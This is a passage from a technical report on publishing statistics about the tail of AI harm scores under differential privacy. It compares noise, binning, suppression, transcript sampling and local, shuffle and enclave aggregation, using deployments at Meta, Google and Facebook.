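"Extreme" has a narrow meaning here. The result concerns the minimum and maximum of a sample, the values at the ends of a boxplot's whiskers. Suppose the model never produces a reply that scores above 0.7, but the program has to allow for anything up to 1. Every value between 0.7 and 1 misses the maximum by only one rank, and the empty stretch is so wide that the program often lands in it. Turned round to apply to the top of the scale, their bound says that the estimate is too high by at least t with a probability of at least

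e^(−εs/2) × (0.3 − t),

where s is the number of people from the target score upwards. For the maximum s is 1, and at ε = 1 the estimate is off by 0.1 or more at least 12% of the time, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. Durfee's search avoids this because it climbs from below and usually stops before it reaches the empty stretch. It may stop a few people early, but as the data grows, those few people's scores get closer and closer to the maximum.

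For a fixed percentile, s grows as the service grows. In the invented week, 10,000 people are above the 99th percentile, and the bound shrinks to e^(−5,000), which is effectively zero. Ramsay and Diaz-Rodriguez prove that the exponential mechanism and its relatives estimate fixed inner quantiles, which include the 99th percentile, about as well as any private method can, as long as there is enough data around the quantile. In their simulations with normally distributed data, Durfee's search did worse than the other three on such quantiles, although Durfee found that it often did better on real datasets.

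The number of people in the tail is therefore a better guide than the percentile. In a service with 1,000 users, ten people are above the 99th percentile, e^(−εs/2) is 0.7% at ε = 1, and the exponential mechanism is usually still safe. At ε = 0.1, e^(−εs/2) is 61%, as bad as for the maximum at ε = 1. A histogram doesn't solve the problem for the maximum either, because with noise of 1.4 per bin, an analyst can't tell a top bin with one person from an empty one. The company therefore shouldn't try to publish the week's single worst score by any of these methods.

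### Dropping small bins

If a company that already drops small groups, as Anthropic does, keeps doing so when it adds noise, it can lose some or all of the tail. For the service with 1,000 users, scaling down the worst-score table puts 10, 5, 5 and 9 people in the four bins above 0.8, so the true share above 0.8 is 2.9%. With a minimum of ten people per bin, only the top bin is kept, and the share falls to 1.0%. With a minimum of 11, all four bins are dropped, and the 99th percentile falls from about 0.95 to below 0.8.

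Noise alone would have distorted the estimate much less than suppression did. The sum of the four noisy bins has a standard deviation of 2.8 people at ε = 1, so the estimate would be 2.9%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, and it would be too high as often as too low. Suppressing bins in the tail always makes the estimate too low. This error grows as the bins get narrower, so a company that splits its top bin to measure severe harm more precisely may remove the severe cases from its histogram.

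Suppression also adds no privacy when the bins are fixed in advance and all of them get noise, because hiding a noisy count is post-processing and doesn't change the privacy guarantee. Suppressing bins based on their *true* counts, before adding noise, breaks the guarantee. With a minimum of ten, for example, a bin with exactly ten people would disappear if one of them left.

Dropping small groups is necessary when the data determines which groups exist. If a language model invents topic labels as it reads, a label such as "threats against the mayor of a named village" may appear only because one person wrote about it, just like a bin that appears only when somebody is in it. The company can't publish noisy counts for every label that might have appeared. It can add noise to those that did and drop any whose noisy count falls below a threshold T. When each user has only one label, a label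 with one user survives with probability

½ · exp(−ε(T − 1)),

and the δ in the privacy guarantee has to cover this chance. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the threshold has to be about 19. A company that publishes both harm scores and topics needs such a threshold for the topics only.

Small noisy counts can still mislead readers, who may think a published count of 3 means three real people. To prevent this, the company can print the margin of error beside each count, or merge neighbouring bins after adding the noise, which drops no one from the tail.

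## How much precision is lost compared with unrestricted access

"Unrestricted access" to the invented week's data could mean that an analyst has every automated score, with no noise or bins. It could also mean that people read transcripts and judge the replies, which they could only do for a small sample. A noisy histogram is less precise than the full list of scores but often more precise than a sample of transcripts, because a program can score every reply.

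If the company only wants to know what happened in that particular week, noise and binning are the only sources of loss. Estimating the model's underlying rate in a typical week also involves some sampling error, which would remain even with the full scores. Karwa and Vadhan (2017), in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, observe that most research on differential privacy had studied how well one can describe a dataset, although most analysts ultimately want to learn about the population behind it.

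### One score per user

Suppose n users each contribute one score, such as their worst of the week, and in a typical week a share τ of them score above the threshold. The number who do so in any one week varies by chance, with a variance of nτ(1 − τ). For a small τ this is nearly nτ, so the standard deviation is about √(nτ). Laplace noise on the count has a variance of 2/ε². The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

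variance of the noisy count ≈ nτ + 2/ε².

*Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (Kao and Reiter, 2025) gives the same result for a share instead of a count. If p is the underlying share, the noisy share has variance p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²), and multiplying by n² gives the formula above.

The noise and the sampling error have equal standard deviations when nτ, the number of people in the tail, is 2/ε². This is 2 people at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.1. The table shows the standard deviation of each error as a percentage of the number of people in the tail.

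| Users | Tail share | People in the tail | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 32% | 14% | 141% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 316% | 1,414% | 14,142% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 10 | 32% | 14% | 141% |
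| 100 million | 1% | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Only the number of people in the tail matters, so a million users with a 0.001% tail are no better than 10,000 users with a 0.1% tail. At ε = 1, the privacy noise is larger than the sampling error in one row, where the expected count is 0.1 people and even exact scores wouldn't help much. At ε = 0.1, it is larger in four of the nine rows.

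The variances of the sampling error and the privacy noise add, so the smaller error contributes little to the total. With ten people in the tail and ε = 1, the noise raises the standard error from 3.2 people to 3.5, an increase of about 10%. With 100 people, the increase is 1%. At ε = 0.1, the tail must contain 1,000 people to keep the increase to about 10%, and 10,000 to keep it to 1%.

Adding the noise has the same effect on precision as discarding at most 2/(ε²τ) users and counting the rest exactly. At ε = 1, this limit is 200 users for a 1% tail, 2,000 for a 0.1% tail and 200,000 for a 0.001% tail, whatever the size of the service. A company with 100 million users would lose little precision by discarding 200,000 of them, while one with 100,000 users couldn't measure a 0.001% tail even without noise.

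A service with enough users therefore loses little precision to privacy, but the number required can be very large. Karwa and Vadhan explain that the privacy noise in an average shrinks as 1/n and the sampling error only as 1/√n, so the noise eventually becomes negligible. They warn that this happens only when n is much larger than (B/εσ)², where B is the bound on the data and σ is its standard deviation. In a tail count, each person contributes a 1 or a 0, so B is 1, σ is about √τ, and n must be much larger than about 1/(ε²τ). That threshold is 100 users for a 1% tail at ε = 1 and 10 million for a 0.001% tail at ε = 0.1.

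These figures assume one noisy count. If the analyst adds up the four bins above 0.8, the noise variance is four times as large, and the noise equals the sampling error at 8 people instead of 2. Separate counts that may overlap are noisier because they share the privacy budget. If the company divides ε = 1 equally among k such counts, the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1.4k. For a 1% tail among a million users, the company could publish about 70 of them before the noise matched the sampling error of 100 people.

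Allowing a small δ makes many more counts possible. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes methods that answer almost n counting questions about n people, each with an error below 1/√n. Sampling error is usually about that size for a common trait but smaller for a rare one, so a company measuring tails could publish somewhat fewer counts before the privacy error exceeded the sampling error.

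The √(nτ) figure assumes that users behave independently. If a way around the model's safeguards spreads on social media, many people enter the tail in the same week, and the weekly counts vary by more than √(nτ). The noise added for privacy is then an even smaller part of the total error.

### A tail of five people

Anthropic's study of election misuse found about five rule-breaking conversations among 250,000. Suppose each person contributed only one conversation, Anthropic had published the count with noise at ε = 1, and the published figure was 5. The standard error from sampling alone is √5, or 2.2, and the noise raises it to √7, or 2.6. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then runs from −0.2 to 10.2.

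The negative lower end suggests that the formula doesn't suit such small counts. Kao and Reiter recommend working backwards from the published figure. For a given underlying rate, the analyst calculates the probability that it produces each possible true count, and the probability that the noise turns that count into 5. The analyst then multiplies these two probabilities and adds up the results over all true counts to measure how well the rate fits the published figure. If the analyst treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 12.4 conversations per 250,000. The same calculation with an exact count of five gives 2.2 to 11.7, so the noise makes the interval about 14% wider.

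Kao and Reiter found in simulations that several kinds of interval did reasonably well, and they judged those calculated this way the most attractive. The method is simplest if the company publishes the raw noisy figure, even when it is negative, as the US Census Bureau did with noisy counts from the 2020 census.

At ε = 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 14, and a true count of five would be indistinguishable from zero. An analyst who ignored the noise would still calculate a narrow interval around the noisy count. Karwa and Vadhan cite a 2014 study by Fredrikson and colleagues, which found that calculating doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from differentially private data without accounting for the noise would lead to unsafe doses.

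### Counting replies instead of people

Noise matters much more for the reply histogram, because the noise must be large enough to mask up to 1,000 replies from one person. In the four bins above 0.8, the noise is 2,828 replies, nearly three times the sampling error of 1,010, so it widens the margin of error on the exceedance rate from 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points.

This threefold loss of precision is the same as discarding 887,000 of the million users and counting the others exactly. The resulting estimate, a rate between 1.07% and 1.13%, is still precise enough for almost any decision about the model.

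The loss is worse further out in the tail. Suppose heavy and light users' harmful replies are spread over the top four bins in the same proportions. The sampling error in the number of replies scoring above 0.95 is then about 160, while the noise is still 1,414. That number is about 20,000, so an analyst with exact scores would know it to within 2%, compared with about 14% with the noise. A doubling of the most serious replies would still be obvious, but a 10% rise might not be.

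With more users, less precision would be lost, because the noise stays the same as the service grows. With about 8 million users in the same proportions, the noise in the four bins above 0.8 would equal the sampling error. If the company published one noisy count above 0.8 instead of four bins, 2 million users would be enough. A lower cap would also reduce the noise, but in this service the bias it causes is far larger than the noise it removes.

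### From ranks to scores

A percentile has an error in its rank, which an analyst has to convert into an error in the score. If f is the density of scores near the percentile, there are about n·f cases per unit of score there, and

error in score ≈ error in rank ÷ (n·f).

In the invented week, 10,178 people have a worst score between 0.95 and 1.00, or about 2,040 for each 0.01 of score. A rank error of 100 people therefore shifts the 99th percentile by about 0.0005. The table gives the standard deviation of each error, converted from ranks to scores in this way. The noise comes from the bins the analyst has to add up, one for worst scores and four for replies.

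| 99th percentile of | Cases per 0.01 of score | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scores, 1 million users | 2,040 | 0.0005 | 0.000007 | 0.00007 |
| Replies, 1 million users | 19,900 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |
| Worst scores, 1,000 users | 2 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The bins are 0.05 wide, which is larger than both errors with a million users, even for replies at ε = 0.1. With 1,000 users at ε = 0.1, the noise alone can move the estimate by more than one bin.

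A small error in rank can cause a large error in score where few cases have scores near the percentile. If nobody scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and the 99th percentile is at the edge of that gap, an error of one rank can move the estimate by 0.2. The estimate can also jump this way with exact scores, because a slightly different group of users could put the percentile on the other side of the gap. Lalanne and colleagues therefore assume, in their results on quantiles of an underlying distribution, that the density near the quantile stays above some minimum m.

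Their error bound for a histogram can never fall below 2Lh/m, however many users there are. Here h is the bin width and L is the fastest rate at which the density changes along the scale. If the density is flat, L is zero and this limit disappears, because spreading the cases evenly across the bin is then correct. Narrower bins lower the limit, but the privacy part of the bound depends on ε times the number of people in a typical bin. Halving the width halves that number, so the company needs twice as many users to keep the same protection against noise.

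Methods that return a quantile directly also trade score resolution against rank error. According to Imola and colleagues, if scores can take b different values, the best methods under pure differential privacy (δ = 0) estimate a single quantile with a rank error of order log(b)/ε. This error does not grow with the number of users, and they cite a proof that the dependence on log b is unavoidable. Recording scores to three decimal places instead of twelve would divide log b by four. A histogram with 20 bins in effect sets b to 20, which keeps the rank error small but leaves the score uncertain within a bin.

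### Averaging the tail

The tail average is the one measure for which theory settles the price of privacy almost completely. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, proves that for scores between 0 and 1 and an ε of at most 1, the best possible private estimate of the average of the worst share τ has an error of order

1/√(nτ) + 1/(εnτ),

up to a maximum of 1. The first term is the sampling error that an analyst with exact scores would face, and the second is the price of privacy. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The result is for the worst case over all possible distributions of scores, so a particular service may do better.

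The effective tail sample size is nτ, and Mansouri calls εnτ the effective *private* tail sample size. For the worst 1% of a million users, nτ is 10,000, so at ε = 1 the sampling term is 0.01 and the privacy term is 0.0001. For the worst 0.001%, nτ is 10, and the terms rise to 0.32 and 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the privacy term for this smaller tail reaches 1, so the guarantee is worthless because it allows an error as large as the whole scale.

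To see why nτ is the right sample size, suppose that a share τ of users have meaningful scores and everyone else has a score of 0. The average of the worst share τ is then the ordinary average of the meaningful scores, and the zeros add no information about it. With a million users and τ = 1%, a method that could estimate this tail average could therefore also estimate an ordinary average from 10,000 people, so it can't be more accurate than the best method for that problem.

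The company can achieve the privacy term just by adding Laplace noise of scale 1/(εnτ) to the exact tail average, because that average has sensitivity 1/(nτ). If everyone scores 0 and one person's score changes to 1, that person is one of the nτ people in the tail, so the tail average rises by 1/(nτ). Mansouri shows that no change to a single score can have a larger effect.

Showing that no other method would do better is harder. The proof compares two situations that a private method can't reliably tell apart. Suppose a service has 10,000 users and wants the average score of the worst 1%, or 100 people, at ε = 0.1. In one situation, everyone scores 0. In the other, five people score 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the tail average is 5/100, or 0.05.

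The two datasets differ in five people's scores. By the group privacy rule, any set of results is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with one dataset as with the other. If a method publishes a value above 0.025 at least 90% of the time when the true answer is 0.05, it must also do so at least about 55% of the time when the true answer is 0. Any private method will therefore often be wrong by 0.025 or more on at least one of the two datasets. In the general proof, the number of people who score 1 is proportional to 1/ε, which gives an error of order 1/(εnτ).

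Mansouri points out that the lower bound in this example would hold even if the method knew the tail's threshold in advance, because the loss of precision comes from averaging a few high scores while hiding each of them. The theorem is about averages and doesn't give an error rate for the 99th percentile itself. However, the two errors in a tail *count* are equal at nτ = 2/ε², and the two terms here are equal at nτ = 1/ε², so the turning points differ only by a factor of two.

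The theorem's privacy guarantee also applies to single records, which suits worst scores because each person has only one. For replies, the company would have to protect up to 1,000 records per person at once. The worst 1% contains 199,000 replies, so one heavy user could change the tail average by about 1,000/199,000, or 0.005. This reduces the effective private sample size from 199,000 to about 199. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.007, which is still well below 0.05, the width of the range for the tail average based on the histogram alone.

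A company that has good reason to publish a tail average should therefore calculate it before deleting the scores and give it part of the privacy budget. With a tenth of the budget, the noise on the average would be about 0.0014 for worst scores. For replies it would be 0.07, so the histogram would be the better source.

The result extends to choosing between versions of a model. If the company scores M versions on the same records and privately picks the one with the lowest tail average, Mansouri shows that the error added by privacy rises only to log(2M)/(εnτ), again ignoring constants. For ten versions, that is about three times the added error for one average.

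### Reading 10,000 transcripts instead

Suppose the company drops the histogram and has staff read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts. If 1% of them are harmful, the standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) = 0.1 percentage points.

With one score for each of a million users, the sampling error of the estimated quantile is 0.01 points, and the privacy noise at ε = 1 adds almost nothing to it. Staff would have to read a million transcripts to match that precision. Reading even 10,000 would take about 330 hours at two minutes each.

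The difference is greater for rare harms. If the rate is 0.001%, there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 transcripts is harmful. Finding none would show only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, which is 30 times the true figure. A noisy count of a million users would have ten people in the tail, give or take 3.5.

Reading is even less practical if the unit is a person, because staff would have to read every reply a person received to find the worst one. In the invented week, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 100 heavy users and would have received about 199,000 replies in total.

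However, these comparisons assume that the automated scores are as accurate as the readers' judgments, and the grader's error doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. For a true rate of 1%, an automated estimate of 1.1% or 0.9% is off by as much as the standard error of the sample of 10,000 read transcripts. If the grader's error is larger than that and the readers judge correctly, the sample gives the better estimate. The privacy noise on a count of a million people, about 0.0001 percentage points, is too small to affect the choice.

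People who can read the transcripts can also learn things that even an exact count would not reveal. They can tell whether a reply gave usable instructions or was part of a novel, whether the user had asked for it, and whether it belongs to a kind of harm that nobody had thought to score. They can also return to the same transcripts later with new questions.

With unrestricted access, the company could both score everyone and read the transcripts with the highest scores. Of 10,000 randomly chosen users, only about 296 would be flagged for a reply above 0.8. Staff could check those replies to estimate the share of flagged users who were false alarms, with a standard error of up to 2.9 percentage points. If the company could pick 1,000 flagged users directly, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, with much less reading. Staff would still need to read some randomly chosen transcripts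 to find harmful replies that the grader had scored too low.

Taking a random sample can also strengthen the privacy of a published count, because an outsider doesn't know whose data is in the sample. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) describes how a smaller sample has more sampling error but allows a larger ε, and therefore less noise, for the same overall protection. For a tail count, sampling makes the estimate less accurate. If the company counted all of its million users with ε = 1, the noise would be about 1.4 people. If it counted a random 1% of them, it could use an ε of about 5.2 on the sample and still guarantee ε = 1 overall. The noise on the sample's count would fall to 0.27 people, but scaling the count up by 100 would raise it to 27. For a tail of 1%, the sampling error would be about 1,000 people.

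The extra protection also depends on keeping the sample secret. Charest and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*, note that the protection can disappear if an attacker knows that a person's record was selected, and that statistical agencies often have to assume attackers know this. The staff who read the 10,000 transcripts would know which ones the company had selected.

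## Where the noise is added, and the errors deployed systems have measured

The calculations so far assume that one trusted aggregator sees every user's exact histogram and adds noise to the totals. Adding the noise on users' own devices instead would protect their harm scores from the company as well as from readers of the published figures, but it would make the tail much harder to measure.

### Who sees the scores

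The earlier sections use the central model, in which users have to trust the aggregator not to copy, lose or misuse the exact scores it receives.

In the local model, each device randomises its report before sending it. The exact score never leaves the device, so the privacy guarantee holds even if someone steals everything the company has collected.

In the distributed model, each device adds a small share of the noise. With a million devices, each could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and the total noise would have the usual standard deviation of 1.4. That is too little noise per device to hide one person's report, so the system has to stop the company from seeing individual reports. It also has to check that enough devices have reported, because if half of them drop out, the noise has only half the variance it needs.

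In the shuffle model, which is related to the local one, devices lightly randomise their reports and a trusted intermediary mixes them before passing them on, so the company can't tell who sent which. *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues, 2025) places the shuffle model between the local and central models in both trust and accuracy.

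A secure enclave keeps the accuracy of the central model but changes whom users have to trust. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes how phones check the enclaves in a system at Meta. The company publishes the enclave's program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The enclave produces a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the program it is running, the program's settings and the material for an encryption key. The phone compares the two fingerprints and checks the settings, including the privacy parameters. It sends data only if everything matches, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it.

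With an enclave, users have to trust the maker of the chip instead of the company's staff. Somebody also has to read the published program to check that it is safe, because a matching fingerprint proves only that the enclave is running it. Meta therefore keeps the program simple, limiting it to adding up histograms, adding noise and dropping small bins. Everything else happens on the phone or after the release. Even so, Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses.

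Local noise makes less sense for most chat services than for phone data. The model usually runs on the company's servers, so randomising the harm score on the user's device would hide it from a company that already has the conversation. Local noise is more useful when the model runs on the device and the conversation never leaves it. For an ordinary chat service, the more practical choice is whether to grade and count replies on its usual servers or inside an enclave. The noise is added centrally in both cases.

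### What local noise costs

The simplest local method is randomised response. Suppose the company asks each device whether its user's worst score of the week was above a threshold. The device gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, these are 73% and 27%. A "yes" is therefore at most e times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, which is the guarantee local privacy requires.

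If 10,000 of a million users are above the threshold, about 7,300 of them say yes. So do about 266,300 of the other 990,000. The company knows the flip rate, so it can subtract the 268,900 yeses that it would expect if nobody were above the threshold. It then divides the remainder by 0.462, the difference between the two probabilities, and gets 10,000 on average. But the number of flipped answers varies by chance, and after the division, the estimate has a standard deviation of

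√n × √(e^ε)/(e^ε − 1),

where n is the number of users. At ε = 1, this is about 960 people, nearly 700 times the central noise. The company would know a 1% tail to within about 10%. A 0.1% tail has only 1,000 people in it and would be lost in the noise.

For a 1% tail, an error of 960 people in a million is about the standard error of reading 10,000 random transcripts. For a 0.1% tail, reading the transcripts would be three times as precise, because sampling error shrinks as harm gets rarer but the noise from flipped answers doesn't. Raising ε to 4 would reduce that noise to 138 people but weaken the privacy guarantee.

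More users also help, but slowly. To bring the noise down to 10% of the tail in the local model, the company would need about 920,000 users for a 1% tail, 92 million for a 0.1% tail and 920 billion for a 0.001% tail. A tail ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many users, compared with ten times as many in the central model.

A local histogram is noisier than a single question. Srinivas and colleagues describe a method in which the device writes its score as a row of zeros with a 1 in the right bin, then randomly flips the entries. Moving a person from one bin to another changes two entries, so each entry can use only half of ε. For the worst-score histogram in the invented week, the noise on each bin would be about 1,980 people. The top bin has 10,178 people, so the 99th percentile would typically be off by about 0.01. That may be tolerable, but the histogram could not locate the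 99.9th percentile, because only 1,000 people are above it, fewer than the noise on one bin.

Counting replies would not give a usable estimate. If each device added enough Laplace noise to hide 1,000 replies, the noise in the sum over a million devices would be about 1.4 million replies, far more than the 219,800 replies that score above 0.8.

Better local methods can't remove this cost. Aamand and colleagues search for a quantile by asking users one yes-or-no question each and choosing each question in light of the previous answers. To find a quantile among B possible scores with a rank error of at most a share α of users, they need on the order of

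log(B)/(ε²α²)

users, and they prove that no local method can do better by more than a constant factor. With 1,000 possible scores, a rank error of 0.1 percentage points and an ε close to 1, that is about 7 million users, ignoring constants. The best central methods need about 7,000 by the same rough reckoning. Asking users in sequence is also slow, and methods that ask everyone at once need more users still when the number of possible scores is large.

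### Hiding people by sampling them

Meta's distributed method adds no noise to the counts. In *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* (Bharadwaj and Cormode, 2021), each device randomly either reports or stays silent, and the aggregator drops every bin with too few reports. An outsider who sees a count of 300 can't tell whether a particular person was among those 300 or stayed silent. The method has to drop small bins because a bin with only one or two people in it would reveal them whenever they reported. For ε = 1 and a δ below 10⁻⁸, about 10% of devices report and the threshold is 20.

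The table compares the three methods for counting people above a threshold, with a million users and ε = 1. The percentages give the error that privacy adds, as a share of the tail.

| Method | 1% tail (10,000 people) | 0.1% tail (1,000 people) | 0.01% tail (100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Sample and threshold | 3% | 9% | Almost always dropped |
| Local randomised response | 10% | 96% | 960% |

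Sample-and-threshold works reasonably well for harms that affect at least about one user in a thousand. Below that rate, it loses rare harms, as does any rule that drops small groups. For example, a harm that affects 100 people in a million produces about ten reports, and the aggregator deletes them.

The method still needs an aggregator that doesn't release the small bins. In *Nebula* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Snyder and colleagues, 2024), a team led by researchers at the browser company Brave replaces the enclave with encryption. Each participating device encrypts its value so that the server can decrypt it only after enough devices have sent the same value. Dummy reports hide how many people share each value the server can't decrypt. Users need to trust only that two servers, run by separate parties, don't collude.

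Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compared the models at ε = 1 on US census records of 15.5 million people. They measured error by adding up the errors in all the bins' shares, which gives a maximum of 2. Central noise had by far the smallest error, at 0.004, compared with 0.19 for Nebula, 0.43 for a shuffle method and 1.66 for local noise. The records combined sex, marital status, race, education and age, which required far more bins than a harm histogram needs, so all the errors would probably be smaller with 20 bins.

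### Meta's test on 100 million phones

Srinivas and colleagues tested Meta's system on nearly 100 million Android phones. The system's design draws on PAPAYA, an earlier Meta system for training machine-learning models on data that stays on people's phones. Each phone recorded how long a sample of its network requests took to get an answer. It sorted the times into 51 bins, one for every 10 milliseconds up to half a second and one for anything slower, and sent the histogram to an enclave. Meta also stored the exact times in a central database so the researchers could check the system's results against them.

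They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the bins' shares. This equals the largest error in the combined share of any set of bins. Without privacy noise, the distance settled well below 0.01. They then set ε to 1 for each release, and δ to 10⁻⁸ for the central and distributed methods.

Central noise made almost no visible difference. Local noise gave an error of about 0.02, roughly ten times that of the other two methods, and the error stayed at that level as more phones reported. Sample-and-threshold did nearly as well as central noise when there was plenty of data. It did noticeably worse on a histogram of how many requests each phone made in one quiet hour, when activity was 34 times lower than over the day, because more bins fell below the threshold.

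Srinivas and colleagues say that an error of 0.02 may be tolerable for many applications. It could be disastrous for a harm tail, since 0.02 is twice the size of an entire 1% tail. The error in the tail itself may be smaller, because 0.02 combines the errors of all 51 bins. If the bins had roughly equal errors, each bin's share would be off by about 0.08 percentage points. A 1% tail that fell in a single bin would then be off by about 8% of its size, and a 0.1% tail would be almost unmeasurable, much as in the randomised-response example.

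The study also estimated the 90th percentile of the network delays with central noise. Once about a quarter of the phones had reported, the estimates were within a few per cent of the true value. Most of the error came from the phones that had not yet reported, and the noise added little. A tree of histograms stayed closer to the noiseless estimate than a flat histogram did, although the flat one is better for the invented week.

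The two results are compatible. Meta used Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise, a tree of h levels needs √h times as much noise on each count as a flat histogram, compared with h times for Laplace noise. A tree can therefore be more accurate once the tail covers more than about h² bins, instead of h³. Srinivas and colleagues recommend 12 levels, which gives 4,096 fine bins, and a tail can easily cover more than 144 of those. With 20 bins and five levels, h² is 25, which exceeds the total number of bins, so the flat histogram is still more accurate.

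Late or missing reports from phones limit accuracy even without noise. Phones checked in at random times over 14 to 16 hours, and some were offline for days. The system had 85% of the data after 16 hours, 90% after a day and just over 96% after four days. A separate test without privacy noise estimated the distribution of requests per phone. After 48 hours, the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions was 0.32 percentage points for a day's data and 0.49 for an hour's. At worst, the value reported as the 99th percentile of the day's data would have been the 98.7th or 99.3rd.

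That error is small, partly because the missing phones resembled the others. Phones with slow connections reported only slightly later than phones with fast ones. The error might be larger for harm scores if, for example, the people who turn off data sharing are also the ones who ask about drugs or suicide. A chat service that scores replies on its own servers does not have to wait for offline phones, but it is still missing data from some users if it includes only those who have given permission.

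Meta's results are the best evidence that central noise adds little error at scale, but they concern network delays. Every phone has network delays, and a tenth of the data lies above the 90th percentile. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the 99.9th percentile of a harm score. The privacy guarantee may also be weaker than the one in the invented week. Srinivas and colleagues define privacy as hiding a single piece of information, and although the most common number of sampled requests per phone was one, a few phones had more than 100.

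### Two systems at Google

Google's transcription app, Recorder, is closer to harm measurement because a language model has to read private transcripts before anyone can count their topics. The noisy counts leave an enclave with ε = 1 for each user. As Lagzdin and Ramage describe it, the phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A key service, also inside an enclave, releases the decryption key only to those steps. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, sorts the transcripts. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check it.

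The same arrangement can run a model that grades the app's own output, for example by checking whether Recorder's summaries are accurate. Grading replies for harm would be technically similar. But the system covers only some transcripts, from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, and Gemma 3 4B is far smaller than the models companies would normally use as graders.

Lagzdin and Ramage do not report how far the noisy histogram was from the true one. To measure this, Google would have to take exact counts out of the enclave, which the system is designed to prevent. Meta could make the comparison because it was willing to keep network delays in an ordinary database. A company with a harm histogram could measure the error by running the whole system on synthetic conversations, or on conversations from users who agree to let it keep their exact scores.

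Google's second deployment had a much smaller ε but a weaker unit of privacy, the single conversation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Gemini to make and edit images. It applied Urania, which groups and summarises conversations, to 2.1 million conversations from early 2026. All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. As in the earlier example, that means an ε of up to 4 for someone with 100 conversations in the data. The researchers could not have capped each person's contribution because they did not know which conversations came from the same person.

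They compared the five main kinds of use by prompt length and by the share of nouns and adjectives, and saw only hints of differences. They write that the noise made it "impossible to make precise comparative statements" about these distributions.

This was true even with 2.1 million conversations because the budget had to cover everything in the paper, including hundreds of groups of conversations and 21 yes-or-no features. A single count at ε = 0.04 would have noise of only about 35 conversations. But the conversations were a random sample, which allows less noise for the same overall guarantee. If the sample contained 1% of the eligible conversations, for example, the statistics could have used a combined ε of about 1.6.

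The study's rarest features are its closest equivalent to a tail. It ranks countries by how often users asked for images in the style of a meme, and the top ten range from 0.7% of conversations in Pakistan and the United States to 0.4% in Brazil. Some of these countries may have had only slightly more than 100 conversations with such requests, the minimum for inclusion. Sampling error alone would then be about 0.06 percentage points, and the privacy noise would add to it. The ranking can distinguish 0.7% from 0.4%, but probably not 0.7% from 0.6%. Tucker-Ray and colleagues call their results directional and to some extent ordinal.

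### What researchers learned from the Facebook URLs dataset

Outside researchers have worked with noisy platform data for several years. In 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with academics studying its effects on elections. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project first planned to use k-anonymity and switched to differential privacy after privacy researchers objected. Facebook wanted to let academics send their own queries to a private system, but no existing software could handle the size and structure of the data, so it released a fixed table in 2020 as a stopgap.

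The table covered 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook. For each one it gave how many users had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by country, age, sex and, in the United States, political leaning. Facebook added Gaussian noise to every count and left negative results as they were to keep sums unbiased. This is the 2020 release that protected single actions, with enough noise to cover everything that 99% of users had done. Kifer and colleagues, several of whom advised Facebook on the release, call that a principled compromise but say that protecting whole users would have been much better.

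The organisers warned from the start that ordinary statistical methods could give wrong answers. Evans and King (2023), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, explain that the noise acts as measurement error, which can shrink an effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign. For example, if an analyst uses a noisy count as the predictor in a simple regression, and the noise varies as much as the true counts do, the estimated effect is half its real size, and more data doesn't help. Evans and King provide corrections for linear regression and descriptive statistics, which make standard errors larger. An analyst would need the same kind of correction to estimate whether harm scores rise with conversation length, for example.

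Other researchers avoided small counts. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains*, worked out how much activity a site needs before its figures are reliable. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, used only news sites in the most-viewed 1% of sites, partly because the noise would have been too large relative to the counts for the rest. This was reasonable for their purposes, since that 1% received over 77% of all views. It would not have helped anyone studying rarely visited sites, or anyone looking for rare harms in a table with that much noise.

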